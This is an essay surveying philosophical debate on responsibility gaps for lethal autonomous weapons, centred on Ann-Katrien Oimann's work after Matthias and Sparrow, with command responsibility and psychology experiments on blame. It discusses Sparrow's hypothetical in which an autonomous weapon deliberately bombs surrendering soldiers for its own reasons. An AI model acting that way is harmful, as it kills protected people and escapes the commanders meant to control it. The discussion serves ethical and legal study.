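# Ann-Katrien Oimann on responsibility gaps after Matthias and Sparrow

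## The arguments of Matthias (2004) and Sparrow (2007)

Ann-Katrien Oimann is a philosopher at Tilburg University who works on moral responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. She took a joint doctorate at KU Leuven and Belgium's Royal Military Academy with the thesis *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare* (2025), then worked for the Belgian Ministry of Defence before joining Tilburg. She asks who, if anyone, is to blame when such a weapon kills people it should have spared, and no human intended this or was careless. Two older papers had answered that sometimes nobody is. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argued this for learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argued it for weapons.

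### The terms

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, found no universally accepted definition but took this to be what most people mean. A remotely piloted drone is not a LAWS, because a human operator picks the target. The Kargu-2 drone is a possible real case. According to a UN panel, it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. No treaty on such weapons exists yet, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without opening negotiations on one, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

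Moral responsibility is more than having caused something. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), imagine a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, which kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible as well, meaning that others may rightly blame or punish her, whether or not they go on to do it. (The same goes for praise and reward when the outcome is good.)

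Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition is that the person had enough control over what happened, and the knowledge condition is that they foresaw it or should have foreseen it. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance is an excuse unless he should have known better, for example because he ignored a warning sign. If somebody had shoved him against the button, he would have lacked control.

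### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. Whoever runs a machine according to the maker's instructions takes on responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, the responsibility returns to the maker. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because exploding is not part of a candle's normal use. Matthias explains both verdicts by control. The operator learns from the manual (an unwritten one, for a candle) what the device will do, and control of it thereby passes from the maker to the operator. Matthias counts both knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives as part of control, so his paper does not separate the control condition from the knowledge condition.

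Matthias gives an example in which nobody has control. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss as it does with other accidents.

Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it later sees similar terrain, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. This vehicle also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that it was sensible to expect similar-looking ground to be similarly passable. The vehicle based its decision partly on data it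 had gathered on Mars, which was never in the original program.

Both stories end with a hole and nobody to blame, but the sandstorm was bad luck, while the second loss comes from the way the machine is supposed to work. Matthias thinks this holds for any machine that learns by trial and error while in use. An office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building has to try things that turn out badly. He imagines one that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. Even with a mathematical proof that the lift would eventually settle on the shortest average waiting times, the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that wait.

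Matthias argues that programmers lost control in steps. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct every line. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer dictates the order of operations but can still read the rules. A neural network has numerical weights instead of readable rules, so the programmer can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. In genetic programming, the programmer does not write the final program, because simulated evolution produces the code.

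Matthias argues that the obvious remedy, having a person check the machine's decisions, often defeats the purpose of using the machine. For example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a pathologist would be pointless if a pathologist had to be there to check it. Other machines work too fast for a person to supervise, or use information that the supervisor lacks.

Makers and operators do usually know roughly how often the machine goes wrong, though. Matthias argues in a footnote that a statistic such as 97% of lifts running close to their best is no guarantee against errors, and so is no help with responsibility. That seems too quick. People often blame each other for running known risks, and much of the later debate is about whether that kind of blame applies to these cases. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible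 for selling the lift, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular failure.

Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility, so that blaming the maker or the operator would be unjust. He thinks planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis need these machines, so he does not propose giving them up. He concludes that morality and the law will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

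### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Matthias mentions missile targeting only as one item in a list, while Sparrow writes about weapons throughout. Sparrow seems to have developed his argument independently, since he neither cites Matthias nor uses the phrase "responsibility gap", which later writers attached to his argument. He is worried about future machines, not cruise missiles that find their own way to a target. The machines he has in mind would act for reasons and revise their beliefs from experience, so their behaviour would not be random, but nobody could fully predict it.

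Sparrow's central case is an aircraft directed by such a machine that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. He rules out a targeting error or confused orders. The machine had reasons for the bombing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps it meant to frighten other soldiers who were watching. In a note, he adds that this is how an observer would describe it, and that the machine may only be weighing battlefield factors internally. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

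The question matters so much to him because he thinks *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about conduct in war, requires someone to be answerable for the deaths. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. The other rules of war also depend on this requirement, since a rule against attacking civilians must apply to somebody, and without culprits no prosecutions can deter the next crime.

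Sparrow grants that keeping a human in charge of every decision to fire would avoid the problem for a while. He doubts this would last, because combat is speeding up, radio links are easy to jam, and a side whose weapons need human approval to fire will lose to one whose weapons don't. He therefore considers each candidate for blame.

Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but otherwise they have two defences. First, they may have told the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway becomes responsible. Second, a machine that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

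Sparrow then considers holding the commanding officer responsible. Armed forces prefer this answer, on the grounds that the officer accepts the risk by sending the weapon into action. Officers who order artillery fire likewise know that shells sometimes land wide, and they remain responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" meant only "unpredictable", the comparison might be close enough. But then users would trust a more autonomous weapon less to hit the right target, whereas armies want these weapons because they expect them to be more accurate. He concludes that autonomous weapons differ from artillery because they choose their targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it, and at some degree of autonomy it is no longer fair to hold the officer responsible for it.

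I̶t is hard to be satisfied with this reply.

Sparrow admits that the sense in which the weapon "could" attack the wrong target has to stay "somewhat mysterious", because he has no theory of free will. Even if the weapon does choose, an officer who knowingly let it choose is not obviously free of responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann later deny that responsibility requires control over what one has set in motion.

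The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow says that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fit target for punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it might satisfy a wish for revenge, but it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people, so that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if they found out it was innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the original purpose of fighting without risking anyone's life. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this condition, though his argument requires only that none will in the foreseeable future.

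Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not control them, yet the children do not understand enough of what they do to be fully responsible for it. This does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to have too much autonomy for the commander to be responsible for their acts, but too little to be responsible themselves. The comparison can also be used against his argument. Lauwaert and Oimann discuss an officer whose child soldier kills civilians, and they expect most people to say that the officer is responsible.

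### The shared argument

Put together, the two papers yield the following argument.

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what brought it about.
2. When a machine learns or chooses for itself in operation, its makers lack that control over some of the harm it causes.
3. Its users, commanders included, lack that control too, and knowingly accepting the risk does not make up for it.
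4. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.

Therefore nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm such machines cause. Oimann reads this conclusion narrowly, as a claim about individual users' retrospective responsibility for the outcome.

Matthias and Sparrow both rely on the first three premises, but only Sparrow adds the clause about accepting the risk and argues for premise 4, since Matthias says that his gap concerns only the human side. Neither gives much support for premise 5, and Sparrow even concedes in a note that other people can share some responsibility for what an autonomous agent does. The knowledge condition, which is not among the listed premises, gives a second way to reach the conclusion, because someone who rejects premise 1 still has to say who is to blame for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

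Sparrow combines the responsibility gap with the just-war requirement that someone be answerable for deaths in war, and concludes that using these weapons is unethical. Holding the commander responsible anyway would only shift the unfairness from the victims to the officer. Matthias identified much the same gap, but thought that society had to keep the machines and repair its practices of assigning responsibility.

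Sparrow accepts that every war will involve some deaths for which no one can justly be blamed, so he takes the just-war demand to condemn only means of fighting that typically have this result. An occasional atrocity like the bombing of the surrendering column is therefore not enough to rule out a weapon. He needs the stronger claim that when a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander is not responsible for any of the resulting deaths, including lawful ones.

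## Oimann's 2023 review: what the gap is and why many solutions miss it

Matthias and Sparrow drew so many replies that it became hard to tell which replies conflicted with each other. In 2023, Oimann sorted the debate by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them.

All three are about what she calls hard cases, in which a LAWS causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. In an easy case, somebody uses the weapon to commit a crime and is plainly responsible. For example, a software engineer might deliberately program it to target civilians, or an operator might send it on an unlawful attack.

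### The narrow sense of the gap

Oimann thinks people disagree about the first question partly because they have different responsibilities in mind. A person can be responsible for designing, producing, deploying or using a weapon. On her reading, Matthias, Sparrow and their allies claim only that no individual user, whether an operator, a commander or a political authority, can be held morally responsible after the event for the outcome a LAWS caused.

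She uses this reading against critics who say that somebody is always responsible. By her account, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that people who risked harm, or made some minimal causal contribution to it, can always be held responsible. She also cites Marino and Tamburrini's *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), which she reads as assigning responsibility to computer scientists, engineers or organisations because of their prior duties. Oimann replies that this may settle who is responsible for the design, but not who is responsible for the outcome as a user. The first responsibility does not replace the second, just as a manufacturer's responsibility for the safety of an ordinary weapon does not replace the soldier's responsibility for how he or she uses it.

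Her summary of Marino and Tamburrini is a little imprecise. They bring in the duties of scientists when they ask who should help write the rules for learning robots, but they bridge the gap itself by moving from moral responsibility to legal liability. Even without a clear causal chain, the law can make parents pay for damage done by children they failed to supervise, and producers pay for harm from goods they profit from. Marino and Tamburrini accept that lack of control may leave nobody *morally* responsible, so they are closer to Oimann than she suggests, and her objection to compensation schemes applies better to their view.

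The obvious worry about the narrow sense is that it preserves the gap by definition, because if only users count, finding a culpable programmer cannot close it. But Matthias and Sparrow's wider claim covered makers and programmers as well as users. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, likewise describes the alleged problem as one in which no one at all is responsible although it seems that someone ought to be. Even Oimann, in the introduction, describes a gap where "no human involved" can or should be held responsible. Showing that a programmer was to blame for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example would refute the wider claim, whether or not the commander was also to blame.

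The restriction to outcomes is much easier to defend than the restriction to users. Being to blame for a careless design is different from being to blame for the deaths that followed, and Oimann is right that her critics need to show blame for the deaths. But that point applies to programmers and commanders alike, so she doesn't need the restriction to users. She also weakens that restriction by counting developers of LAWS among the people who might be responsible for a weapon's use, because they make some of the targeting decisions that users alone used to make. If a developer were responsible for the outcome in that way, even the narrow gap would presumably close.

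The definition does not refute Köhler, Roughley and Sauer either. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it may go wrong is a user who risked harm. We still need an argument to show whether that makes the commander responsible for the resulting deaths or only for the decision to deploy the weapon.

Philosophers continued to disagree about the definition after the review. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. Their point about indirect blame would not count against a gap that concerns only users. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, compared the definitions in use, judged the concept defective and proposed two replacements: the difficulty of identifying who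 is to blame, and a misalignment of control. The first differs from Oimann's gap, which would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

### Many hands

Oimann also thinks people confuse responsibility gaps with the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the many people who contributed to a harm. In a typical case, a company or ministry is responsible for a bad outcome, although none of its members seems to be.

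Oimann, following earlier work on the subject, says that even an investigation that established exactly who had contributed what would not solve this problem, because the group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. The problem still differs from a responsibility gap, because the group is a responsible agent and in a gap there is none. She adds that responsibility does not come in a fixed amount that leaves each person with less as more people share it, so the number of people involved can't be what produces the gap.

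That last point seems right, since one officer with one learning weapon would be enough to raise Sparrow's question. The appeal to the group is weaker because, as Oimann mentions in a note, philosophers dispute whether groups can be morally responsible at all. If they can't, nobody is responsible in a case of many hands either. If they can, perhaps an army can be responsible for what its weapons do. But that would leave the narrow gap open, since it concerns only individuals, just as a ministry's responsibility leaves its officials blameless. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap*, rejects the separation altogether and argues that the responsibility gap reduces to many hands and collective agency.

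### Tools or soldiers

The remaining disagreement about whether gaps exist comes from two ways of thinking about the weapon. Writers who deny the gap tend to treat a LAWS as a tool whose "decisions" are delayed human decisions. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, for instance, holds that weapons are objects and human beings are subjects, with no sliding scale between them. Writers who believe in the gap tend to compare the weapon to a soldier, because it has some discretion in how it reaches a goal. In their view, it replaces the user rather than just equipping one, as older weapons did.

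Oimann thinks LAWS are more than tools and may differ less from soldiers than it seems. She cites Merel Ekelhof's study of an F-16 attack on a military base with GPS-guided weapons. Other air force personnel plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area, enters the coordinates and presses the switch, and the computer suggests when to release the weapon. Oimann still refuses to treat LAWS as moral agents, because their original software and their hardware limit what they can decide.

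The F-16 case shows that some pilots decide less than people imagine, but not that machines decide more. Other people chose the target, so someone can be asked about that choice. Sparrow thought such a person would be missing.

### Whether such harms are accidents

On the second question, some writers reply that gaps are nothing new. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith and Dan Saxon, who point out that human soldiers and existing complex weapons also cause deaths for which nobody answers. Others say the harms are simply accidents. Köhler compares AI systems to animals that people use as instruments. In Oimann's account, he holds that a police dog's handler is to blame if they skipped a precaution, but that nobody is responsible if everyone took due care and the dog still hurt somebody.

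In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) worked out a version for weapons, starting with the example of a bridge. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses, and so is a driver who takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if the bridge falls after rain of a kind expected once in 300 years, and building it to survive such rain would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability required of a system its "tolerance level". A weapon's tolerance level might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants. If regulators set the level properly, engineers met it and commanders kept to the conditions of use, nobody would be to blame for the resulting non-combatant deaths.

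An army that sends robots shifts risk from its own soldiers to foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. To meet this objection, Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The civilians' risk of unjust death must be lower from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force, and it must also be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off as long as the risk of that is smaller than the risk from the floods it prevents.

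They call what remains a "blameworthiness gap" and reject the gap Sparrow described, because adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings, and they think the same of people who deploy nearly autonomous robots. They also separate responsibility from blame. A company that sells a malaria drug known to cause occasional hallucinations is responsible for them and may owe compensation, but it isn't to blame if the drug is worth having. Oimann misses this distinction when summarising such harms as accidents "for which no one is responsible".

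Oimann complains that the accident view explains the gap away. This describes the view without refuting it, and she refers to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for counter-arguments. They object that the view assumes someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as for bridges, which is the question in dispute. They also worry that the phrase "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, and they note that courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying on professional opinion alone.

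Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, raise a different objection, that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for a wrong. But an employee can do wrong, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone has done wrong when a carefully built machine fails. The first objection from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci is stronger, because somebody has to estimate *r*₂ before the weapon goes to war, and the estimate may not hold if the weapon keeps learning there.

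### Three remedies

Oimann discusses four kinds of remedy and rejects three of them. The fourth is collective and command responsibility, which she wrote about in later work.

Some writers treat the gap as a lack of information. If engineers could open the black box and trace each step from cause to effect, they would find the responsible person. Saxon even suggests that the recordings autonomous drones make could help to establish individual criminal responsibility. Oimann answers that tracing can at best identify who caused the harm, which is a different matter from who is morally responsible for it. In ordinary hierarchies, she adds, a subordinate's discretion loosens the causal connection between an order and its result, and yet responsibility still flows upward. (This also helps her opponents, who can ask why a machine's discretion should be different.)

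Here she cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who argue that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with responsibility gaps. Even with such algorithms, a few experts may come to understand a system only slowly and after the harm. And a trained commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can be culpable, without any explanation of how it works, for deploying it on a mission that ends in unlawful killing. Oimann does not discuss the commander example. It comes close to denying the narrow gap, because the commander is a user, but the culpability Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe is for the decision to deploy.

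The second group of remedies are practical arrangements. States could adopt strict liability, which requires no fault, or oblige companies and governments to compensate victims. Officers could also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a robot does. Oimann says such schemes at best settle who pays. She relies on John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap. People tend to look for someone to punish after a morally harmful outcome, but when a robot causes it, they may find no suitable candidate. Compensated victims would still feel resentment, and Oimann holds that a thorough solution has to make retribution possible.

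This is a demanding requirement, because in a hard case nobody acted intentionally or carelessly, so there may be no one who deserves punishment. Wanting to punish someone is not evidence that anyone deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher for a different danger, that people will look for a scapegoat. Oimann's objection shows that compensation and blame are separate problems, but not that every harm must have a culprit.

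The third remedy is to hold the machine responsible. Thomas Hellström expects people to assign more responsibility to robots as robots gain autonomy. Daniel Tigard suggests that people could sanction a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code, even though it cannot suffer. Oimann replies that this misrepresents current technology, for the same reasons she denies that LAWS are moral agents. Her reply would need reassessing if the technology changed.

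### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the whole debate has been too narrow. They distinguish four gaps:

- In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong, such as an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that relied on AI.
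- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from officials, perhaps because a private contractor built the system that makes the decisions.
- In an active responsibility gap, people who design or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Learning machines are only one cause of responsibility gaps. Bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI, and secrecy, outsourcing and poor training add to the other three gaps, so the two philosophers distrust any single technical or legal fix.

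Their own remedy is "meaningful human control", which they take from earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It applies to the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, and has two conditions. Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in design, development or use to know what the system can and cannot do, to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and to be able to live up to that role.

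Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate tracking with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. They think some blame also falls on the company, which chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and on the state authorities, who allowed it in order to attract technology firms.

Tracing is meant to ensure that somebody can fairly be blamed, but it may not close Oimann's gap. Someone can know a weapon's limits in general without foreseeing a particular strike, so Matthias would say that the gap is still there. A note in the paper also gives present-day battlefields as a setting that may be too hard for machines to interpret, so for many autonomous weapons, meaningful human control might mean not using them.

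Oimann cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci only in footnotes, where she borrows their point about explainability and their label "fatalists" for those who think the gap cannot be closed. She assesses neither their four-part scheme nor meaningful human control. The omission matters because none of her objections to the other remedies obviously applies to meaningful human control. Of their four gaps, the culpability gap is closest to hers, since both concern blame after the event. But theirs covers designers and regulators as well as users, and they trace it partly to the problem of many hands, which she keeps separate.

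### A conditional conclusion

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke complain that overviews like Oimann's clarify the debate but don't solve anything, and may even make a solution harder. They would hold the user responsible. A machine has no right of its own to act freely, because it can't recognise other people's rights or be blamed for violating them. It acts under a right that the user lends it, so the user is answerable before the machine does anything. This argument addresses the narrow gap directly, but only for someone who already accepts that users can be responsible for outcomes they didn't control or foresee.

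Oimann concludes that if one accepts that there is a gap in the narrow sense, closing it is "not so easy." A thorough solution would have to treat the gap as more than an empirical problem and reflect the growing autonomy of the weapons, without treating them as people or excusing every human involved.

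## Command responsibility and shared responsibility, 2023 to 2024

The remaining remedy in Oimann's review is to hold the people who command the weapon responsible for what it does. Armies already hold officers responsible for crimes committed by human soldiers, and the doctrine for this in international law is called command responsibility.

### The doctrine and the Yamashita case

Under command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable if the superior had actual control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Oimann and Salatino (2025) summarize the doctrine this way in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, which the journal *AI and Ethics* first put online in July 2024. The statute of the International Criminal Court includes the doctrine. Most courts treat it as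 liability for the subordinates' crimes, but some judges think the superior commits a separate crime by failing to act.

The doctrine appeals to people who worry about LAWS because ordinary criminal liability requires intent or recklessness and a direct causal link to the harm. A commander whose weapon picked the wrong target usually has no guilty intent and did not carry out the attack. Command responsibility can make the commander liable for harm they caused only indirectly, through poor supervision.

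Lawyers already disagreed after the Second World War about how far command responsibility should reach. A US military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, including the Manila massacre. The prosecution had no evidence that he ordered the crimes or knew of them. Yamashita said his communications and command structure had broken down, and he would have punished the culprits harshly if he had known. The commission's standard allowed a conviction without control or knowledge, and two justices of the US Supreme Court wrote strong dissents.

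Oimann's hard cases, in which nobody acted intentionally or carelessly, create a similar problem. A commander who had reason to expect a crime and took no reasonable measures against it was at least careless, so that is not a hard case, while a commander who took every reasonable measure is not liable. The current doctrine therefore seems not to cover the cases that make up the responsibility gap. Courts could extend it to them only by dropping a requirement, as the commission did with Yamashita, and Sparrow's complaint that this is unfair to the officer would apply again.

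### Supervision and shared responsibility

Some philosophers use the idea of hierarchy without the legal requirements of command responsibility. Oimann takes Sven Nyholm as the clearest example. Nyholm thinks a military robot collaborates with people who supervise it and have authority over it, rather than acting independently. He compares it to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches to make sure the child does it properly. The people in charge of a robot likewise start the action, and if the robot behaves badly, they will change its software or stop using it. Nyholm concludes that they bear significant responsibility for what it does.

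Jai Galliott also thinks in terms of collaboration. On his view, everyone involved in using an autonomous system keeps a share of responsibility, even if they were never in complete control. Unlike Nyholm, he allows that the machine may bear some of the responsibility.

The gardening example is less helpful for a weapon out of radio contact. The parent can step in before the child pulls up the roses, whereas rewriting the software after an atrocity affects only later missions. De Jong (2020), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, reads Nyholm as proposing new norms under which human commanders answer for their robots' misdeeds. Against this, De Jong cites John Danaher's warnings that such norms may not match people's judgements about who deserves punishment and are hard to apply to fragmented organisations. Armies are better placed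 than most organisations to apply them, since they have a chain of command.

### Himmelreich on what a commander controls

Nyholm did not offer a full theory of why supervisors are responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, tries to supply part of one. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, leaves the knowledge condition aside, and argues that the commander has control of the right kind. By his definition, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order that meets two conditions:

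1. If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. Both conditions hold, so the commander controls the bombing. Now suppose the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. The weapon bombs one target, but under the same order it might have bombed another or none. The commander therefore doesn't control whether the weapon bombs this particular target. Himmelreich says the commander does control a "probabilistic outcome", namely that the weapon bombs some target or none. He says the commander controls "a risk of harm" but not the harm.

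Himmelreich applies this to a variant of Sparrow's example in which the drone mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets, a possibility Sparrow had ruled out. In his view, the commander must answer for taking the risk but is not responsible for that particular bombing. He knows that many people will find this odd, and offers the case of a killer whose machine randomly kills one of two victims. The killer controls the fact that one of them dies but not which one, and is still plainly responsible. Himmelreich thinks we can keep that verdict and explain it by the killer's control over the broader outcome.

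A killer has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case in which a well-meaning commander sends mountain rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is risky. The climber and a ranger die. The commander has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but is blameworthy only under further conditions, such as negligence or recklessness.

The killer's case supports Himmelreich less than he suggests, because somebody dies there whichever way the machine turns, while a patrolling weapon may harm no one. "Some target or no target" is true of every mission, so the commander's order determines only that the weapon goes out.

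Oimann mentions Himmelreich only in passing, among writers who think that military hierarchy can solve at least part of the problem. Oimann and Salatino list him as a defender of applying command responsibility to LAWS. This overstates his position, in which the commander answers for a risk, may not be to blame, and is not responsible for the particular deaths. Oimann's narrow gap concerns responsibility for those deaths.

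### Oimann's doubts

In the 2023 review, Oimann grants that commanders would still decide where, when, how and against whom to use force, and that they choose to hand over some of their control. She finds it plausible that they therefore remain responsible, but gives reasons to hesitate.

Commanders train their human subordinates, but other people, who may never come near the battlefield, largely determine how a LAWS behaves. The commander also cannot predict what it will do, since its behaviour depends on interactions between its components, a chaotic environment and the enemy's actions. This is a problem for the knowledge condition, because with software this complex it would be very hard to say, let alone prove, how much the commander should have known. At worst, the commander would be blamed merely for holding a certain rank.

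She also reports an objection from Thompson Chengeta and others that command responsibility requires wrongdoing by a subordinate. On their view, a LAWS cannot act consciously, so it commits no crime that the commander could be held responsible for.

Chengeta's objection is serious in law, because a court cannot convict a superior over a crime that nobody committed. Someone who claims only that the commander is *morally* responsible could reply that the deaths are bad enough even without a guilty subordinate. The point about training seems weaker to me than the point about prediction, because officers often take over units that someone else trained. But they can usually guess what trained soldiers will do, and they may not be able to guess what a learning weapon will do.

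### Whom people blame

Oimann and Adriana Salatino, who works in the life sciences department of the Royal Military Academy, compare the philosophical proposal with psychological evidence in their joint paper. They first examine whether people can see a machine as a subordinate, and apparently people can. US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their PackBot robots names and battlefield promotions, risked their lives to protect them, and mourned their "deaths". In experiments, people are also willing to blame robots, and more so when the experimenters describe the robot as autonomous.

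The best evidence about commanders comes from Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), a survey based on Sparrow's example. They analysed answers from 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Each participant read one of two versions of a story in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

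Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to balk at calling a machine morally responsible. They held the general more responsible for sending the robot than for sending Woods, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. (Oimann and Salatino, who wrote before the study's publication, report no difference for Japan.) But they held the general less responsible for sending the robot than they held Woods for dropping the bomb himself.

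Oimann and Salatino infer from this last comparison that the participants thought some responsibility does not pass from the machine to the commander. That is true, but the participants assigned that responsibility to the robot, and the average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. If philosophers are right that a robot can't be responsible, the participants were mistaken, and the survey cannot show who should have received the robot's share.

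### Whether commanders feel responsible

Oimann and Salatino then turn from the people who judge commanders to the commanders themselves. They rely on research into the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. Psychologists often measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between a key press and its effect. Estimates tend to be shorter when people press the key by choice than when the movement is involuntary, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

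In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this method on 36 women in groups of three, and analysed data from 35. The women took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. One key also gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. In some rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander chose, the agent had to obey, and both earned money from each shock.

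| Role | Average estimate of the delay | Stated responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, obeying orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander, only watching | 475 ms | – |

By the indirect measure, commanders had no more sense of agency when they gave orders than when they watched somebody else decide, possibly because they spoke their orders without pressing anything. A second experiment therefore had commanders send their orders by pressing a key. It involved 33 women, and the analysis included 31 of them. The commanders' estimates still did not differ between rounds in which the agent had to obey and rounds in which she could refuse.

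Oimann and Salatino conclude that commander and subordinate both feel less responsible in a hierarchy, and that the true responsibility gap may lie there, with or without machines. The results do not quite support this. Commanders who were asked directly reported about as much responsibility as people who had acted freely themselves, and in the second experiment they reported 90% responsibility when the agent had to obey. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they *should* feel responsible and answer accordingly. They may be right, but perhaps the commanders did feel responsible, and estimates of fractions of a second measure something else, such as how closely a person is involved in a movement.

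*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on how responsible people feel when they order a robot or a human to deliver shocks. Oimann and Salatino cite what appears to be an earlier version from 2021, and report that commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human. In the published brain-scanning study, the 38 participants in the behavioural analysis rated their responsibility at 82% with a robot and 81% with a human, and the statistical tests were inconclusive about whether the ratings differed. People who merely passed on the experimenter's orders rated their responsibility at 56%. The participants also ordered about 24 of a possible 60 shocks whether a robot or a human carried out the order.

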